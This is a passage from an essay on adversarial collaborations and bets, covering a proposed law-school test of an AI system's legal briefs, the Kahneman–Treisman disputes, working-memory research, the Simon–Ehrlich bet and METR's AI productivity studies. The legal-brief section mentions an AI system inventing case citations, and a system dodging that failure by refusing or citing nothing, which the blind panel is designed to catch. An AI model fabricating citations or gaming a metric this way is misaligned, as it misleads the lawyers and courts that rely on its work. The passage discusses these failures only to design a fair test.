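**Elicitation budget.** Elicitation means finding the instructions and tools that bring out a model's best work. The optimist gets two weeks, $10,000 and 50 practice disputes, then hands over a system that nobody may change. The system can search legal databases and check its own drafts, but no person may choose among the drafts. The law school also runs a smaller test with a plain prompt, because the gap between 36% and 73% in the Turing tests shows that either figure alone could mislead.

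Before the run, each side gives the law school its probability for every possible verdict. Neither side can see the other's forecast until both have submitted theirs.

**Blind panel.** Three lawyers whom both sides accept check every citation that the program cannot verify. They also judge whether each brief is good enough to file, since a system could avoid inventing cases by citing none. A refusal or an unusable brief fails this second test. The law school mixes in briefs by human lawyers and removes anything that would identify the author. It also plants 60 invented citations in the human briefs to test the checking itself, as Jones and Bergen did by including ELIZA. If the program and panel catch all 60, they probably miss fewer than 5% of such inventions.

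**Ambiguous outputs.** A citation with a wrong page number or misspelled name counts as a clerical error if it clearly points to one real case. A citation that the panel cannot trace within two days counts as invented. If the panel cannot agree on whether a citation is invented, the law school calculates the result both ways and announces a verdict only if both results give the same one.

**What each result would change.** Both sides sign a statement like this before the first brief:

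| Briefs with an invented case, out of 773 | What the result shows | What each side accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The rate is below 1% | The skeptic stops citing invented cases as a reason not to use this system for such briefs |
| 4 to 13 | The test cannot tell | Neither side claims victory |
| 14 or more | The rate is above 1% | The optimist withdraws the claim and advises lawyers to check every citation |

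A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would land in the middle row more than half the time, even though the optimist's claim is correct. The optimist may therefore want a larger test, and should ask for it before the law school commissions the disputes. The skeptic may want a threshold of 0.1% instead of 1%, which is reasonable for a firm that files thousands of briefs a year, but the test would then need about 3,000 briefs to show that the failure rate is below the threshold, even if the system never failed.

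## Why people still disagree after the result

The losing side may not accept the result even after signing a statement like the one in the legal brief test. Kahneman discovered this in the early 1980s, when he and Anne Treisman disagreed about the role of attention in how people perceive moving objects. In February, they were invited to speak at a conference that November, and Kahneman suggested running experiments until then to find out who was right.

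Daniel Kahneman designed a study and got Anne Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she had a plausible explanation of why it fit her theory. He tried again, and the same thing happened. Eventually she grew exasperated and designed a test of his theory. He accepted it as fair, she got the result she expected, and he explained it away too. They took eight more years to publish the experiments, and neither changed their mind.

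Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point" benefit, because Treisman, who was always clever, became extraordinary at those moments. He did not think either of them had been dishonest. Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory to what it predicts. To see how the theory could survive the opposite result, they would need an extra assumption, which is hard to think of if the test is a serious one. So they provisionally agree that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can more easily work backward from it to a slightly different theory. They then believe their only mistake was failing to see that the experiment proved nothing.

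A theory's author can easily find a way to explain a surprising result, even if the theory is false. Suppose the theory has 20 minor assumptions that the author could change, and each change independently has a 10% chance of accounting for the result. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Such an explanation therefore deserves little weight until it has passed a test of its own.

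Kahneman had argued that people regret their actions more than their failures to act, but Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they did not do. Kahneman replied that this kind of regret was wistful rather than intense. The three of them tested his reply in an experiment, which showed that regret over not acting was mostly wistful but could also be intense, so both sides had been wrong.

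### What collaborators say afterward

Isch and colleagues asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponents had moved toward them. Nobody said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough.

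This pattern is suspicious because a result that favors one side should disappoint the other. But the sample was biased. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Scholars whose theories did well may also have been more willing to answer, and those who suspect their theory is weak may never agree to a joint test. The survey relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs, so it could not measure how much anyone's views had changed.

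People who changed their minds only slightly may have been right to. One person who had arbitrated several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought that no result so far had justified a complete change. In the 2023 study of AI catastrophe, the forecasters' estimates also moved only slightly.

*How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes a much longer collaboration. Three laboratories spent several years testing rival theories of working memory, the small amount of information that people can hold in mind and use. Volunteers memorized a series of letters, checked simple sums for ten seconds, and then recalled the letters. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each volunteer got about 80% right on each task alone, then looked for a drop in accuracy when volunteers did both.

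Robert Logie's team thought separate parts of the mind handle the two tasks, so the tasks should barely interfere with each other. Nelson Cowan's team and a third team, led by Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos, expected the tasks to compete for attention. In a second study, the researchers told volunteers aged 18 to 81 which task to prioritize.

| Question | Logie | Barrouillet and Camos | Cowan | Result |
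|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does memory for letters get worse? | Little or not at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does arithmetic get worse? | No | Yes | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Does doing both cost older people more? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are older people worse at prioritizing? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each theory got two of these four predictions right. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023) reports that none of the project's 15 experiments completely matched any team's predictions. Cowan and colleagues admit that their differences remain "rather entrenched."

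Still, the theories became more alike, because all three teams trusted the data and had to account for them. Cowan accepted that people may store a little information outside the focus of attention. Barrouillet and Camos added separate stores for sounds and images. The teams also learned more about why arithmetic had barely suffered. When volunteers also had letters to memorize, fewer reported counting to do the sums and more reported remembering the answers. Researchers got very similar reports in a new experiment where they asked after every trial. Logie considers this change in method a large part of the explanation.

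### When standing firm is reasonable

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nobody can test a theory by itself, because a prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the equipment works and the participants understood the instructions. A failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Apple's River Crossing test, for example, relied on every puzzle having a solution, and some did not.

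The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* gives an example from research on visual memory. One theory holds that people store each item completely or not at all, and another holds that they store items with varying precision. The original articles supported the all-or-nothing theory. A reanalysis that examined their auxiliary assumptions found that the same evidence favored the varying-precision theory.

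Reasonable people can therefore react very differently to the same failed prediction. Suppose the prediction is certain to succeed if both the theory and one auxiliary assumption are true, and that it is equally likely to fail whether one or both are false. Someone who gave the theory probability t and the assumption probability a, and considered them independent, should now give the theory

t(1 − a) / (1 − ta)

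| | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, before the result | 90% | 30% |
| Assumption, before the result | 70% | 95% |
| Theory, after the result | 73% | 2% |
| Assumption, after the result | 19% | 93% |

Both people updated correctly, yet the gap between them grew from 60 percentage points to 71. To narrow it, they would have to test the assumption directly. If the assumption proved true, the supporter would have to give up the theory. Dehaene's suggestion that volunteers' minds wandered during the consciousness experiment is one such assumption, and researchers could check it by giving them a task that holds their attention until the picture disappears.

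The timing of an objection also matters. Marcus had refused to join Alexander's image bet because he thought it was a bad test, so his reply after the result was not an excuse made up in hindsight. Treisman offered her explanations only after she had accepted the tests as fair.

Cowan and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to judge changes to a theory. A change is progressive if the revised theory can still make good sense of the wider evidence, including the new result, and degenerative if it is an awkward addition that only protects the theory's core. They warn that theorists tend to consider their own changes progressive and their rivals' degenerative, so opponents may also disagree about which kind of change has been made.

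Someone can also lose a bet through bad luck. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned that population growth would make resources scarce, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bet that the total price would rise faster than inflation over ten years, with the loser paying the difference. The inflation-adjusted price fell by 36%, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, in 1990 dollars.

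Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, calculated who would have won the Simon–Ehrlich bet if it had started in other years. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007, and the one he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him. But Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined*, found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time between 1900 and 2019 if war years are excluded. Nobody betting in 1980 could have ruled out a war, so Kiel and colleagues' method is a fairer test of whether Simon was lucky.

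Neither percentage is very precise, because the periods overlap and the data cover only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won in five decades out of ten. Even if Simon's chance of winning had been 70% under his own theory and 39% under Ehrlich's, his win should have raised a neutral onlooker's confidence in his theory only from 50% to 64%.

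Ehrlich could therefore lose the bet and reasonably keep much of his view. He had less reason to complain about the measure, since he had accepted it and helped choose the metals. The result of a longer bet might still have depended on the choice of metals. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner tracked all the metals except tungsten and found that, after inflation, only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980.

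### Belief that outlasts its evidence

People also hold on to beliefs after they accept that the evidence was wrong. The psychologist Lee Ross asked people to guess which suicide notes were genuine and told them how well they had done. He then explained that there had been a mix-up and the feedback meant nothing. The people who had been praised still rated their own empathy higher than the people who had been criticized did.

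An important chapter of Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of behavioral priming, including one that found that people walk more slowly after thinking about old age. He publicly retracted the chapter after other researchers largely discredited these studies, but he could not think of a single important opinion he had changed as a result.

If the studies had given him good reason to become more confident, discarding them should have made him less confident. Suppose their results were four times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. They would have raised his confidence from 50% to 80%, and discarding them should have returned it to 50%, unless he had found other evidence in the meantime.

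Loyalty makes it harder for people to change their minds. Kahneman thought that people believe what those they love and trust believe, especially in politics and religion. He met a milder form of this loyalty when he, a psychologist known for studying how intuition fails, worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how well experts' intuition works. Colleagues in both camps objected to the collaboration. The two men took six or seven years to agree on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. They became close friends, but Klein remained an admirer of intuition and Kahneman a critic.

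A bet can fail to persuade someone even when its terms are clear and the measurement is good. In 1870, John Hampden, who believed that the earth was flat, offered to bet £500 that nobody could show a curve in the surface of a body of water. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted and chose a straight six-mile stretch of canal in eastern England. If the earth is a sphere of radius R, the water halfway along a canal of length d rises above a straight line between its ends by

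d²/(8R) = 36 / (8 × 3,959) miles ≈ 6 feet

Wallace put a telescope on a bridge at one end and placed markers at the same height above the water, one halfway along and one at the far end. Through the telescope, the middle marker appeared well above the far one. Hampden's referee saw the same view and said it proved the water was flat.

John Henry Walsh, a magazine editor who held the stakes, awarded the money to Wallace. Hampden spent years attacking Wallace in letters and pamphlets and went to prison for libel. He also sued Walsh and got his £500 back, because English law did not enforce bets. Hampden could not blame his loss on the auxiliary assumptions, because air usually bends light in a way that hides part of the earth's curve, and correcting for this would have strengthened the case against him.

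### AI changes before the argument ends

Cowan and his opponents could spend years on their experiments because human memory stayed the same. In a dispute about AI, the model tested may be obsolete before the two sides agree on what the result means.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested whether AI helped programmers work faster. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also paid 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts for accurate forecasts.

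| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 80 minutes |

AI slowed the developers down by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterward they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. Their forecasts correlated well with how long the tasks took, so they were not poor judges of time in general. But they did each task only once, so they could not compare its time with and without AI. Some also said AI made the work take less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

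Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, many of them auxiliary assumptions that an optimist might question. For example, more than half the developers had never used Cursor, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount. The researchers found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might help more on small or unfamiliar projects, and that future models might speed up even these developers.

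That last point gave optimists a reasonable reply, but anyone can say "wait for the next model" after any failure. To make it a prediction, an optimist has to name a date and the speedup they expect by then.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

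The experiment had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

Withheld tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit, but would save 60% on the quarter of their work that they hold back. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is

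0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 60% = 18%

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the tasks and developers missing from the experiment. It estimated a 20% speedup, using assumptions its author chose to produce a high figure. METR said the speedup could be much higher for those tasks and developers, but also warned that developers' own estimates can be unreliable.

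METR considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce the number of withheld tasks but drive away more developers. The more strongly people believe in AI, the harder it is to find anyone willing to work without it for comparison.

The results of both experiments are easy to misuse. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned of posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI is a similar mistake, because the slowdown was measured with the tools developers used in early 2025.

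People may also start arguing about a different measure. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive but that the gains did not fully reach software output. With AI agents, reviewing code took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An optimist who cites the faster coding and a skeptic who cites the bottleneck in review would both be right.

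Rapid change sometimes helps settle an argument. Litt changed his mind about AI mathematics after a series of increasingly strong results, which were hard to attribute to bad luck or one faulty assumption.

### Whether onlookers change their minds

Kahneman did not think adversarial collaboration had to persuade the adversaries. In his view, everyone eventually sees which theory is improving and which is only being defended, "except perhaps the theorist." According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Melloni, who helped lead the consciousness experiment, agrees that the theorists do not need to change their minds.

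Kahneman's main evidence was the decline of behavioral priming. The researchers who had reported the effects never conceded, but he said everyone now knew that a graduate student should not stake a career on those effects. This suggests that onlookers can respond to evidence even when the people involved do not. It is weaker evidence about adversarial collaboration, because the onlookers were responding to failed replications, often by critics. Kahneman had urged priming researchers to repeat one another's experiments, but almost none agreed.

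Cowan and colleagues also argue that joint publications help outsiders reach a better-informed view, because both sides accept the data. That seems plausible, but they did not measure whether any outsiders changed their minds. The consciousness experiment is less encouraging. Its first audience favored integrated information theory, but the letter calling that theory pseudoscience followed within three months.

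Onlookers can also draw broader conclusions than one result supports. A single ten-year bet could not show that scarcity is not an important problem, but Kiel and colleagues note that most environmental economics textbooks tell the story of Simon's victory, and that some commentators treat it as proof of that claim.

Researchers could measure the effect on onlookers. Before a joint result appears, they could ask people outside both camps for their probabilities, then randomly give half of them the joint report and the other half separate articles by the two sides. If the joint report is more persuasive, its readers' probabilities should end up closer together than those of the other group, whichever theory they favored at the start. The 88 experts who made forecasts for METR's first trial were a suitable group, and researchers could have asked them for new forecasts after they read the result.
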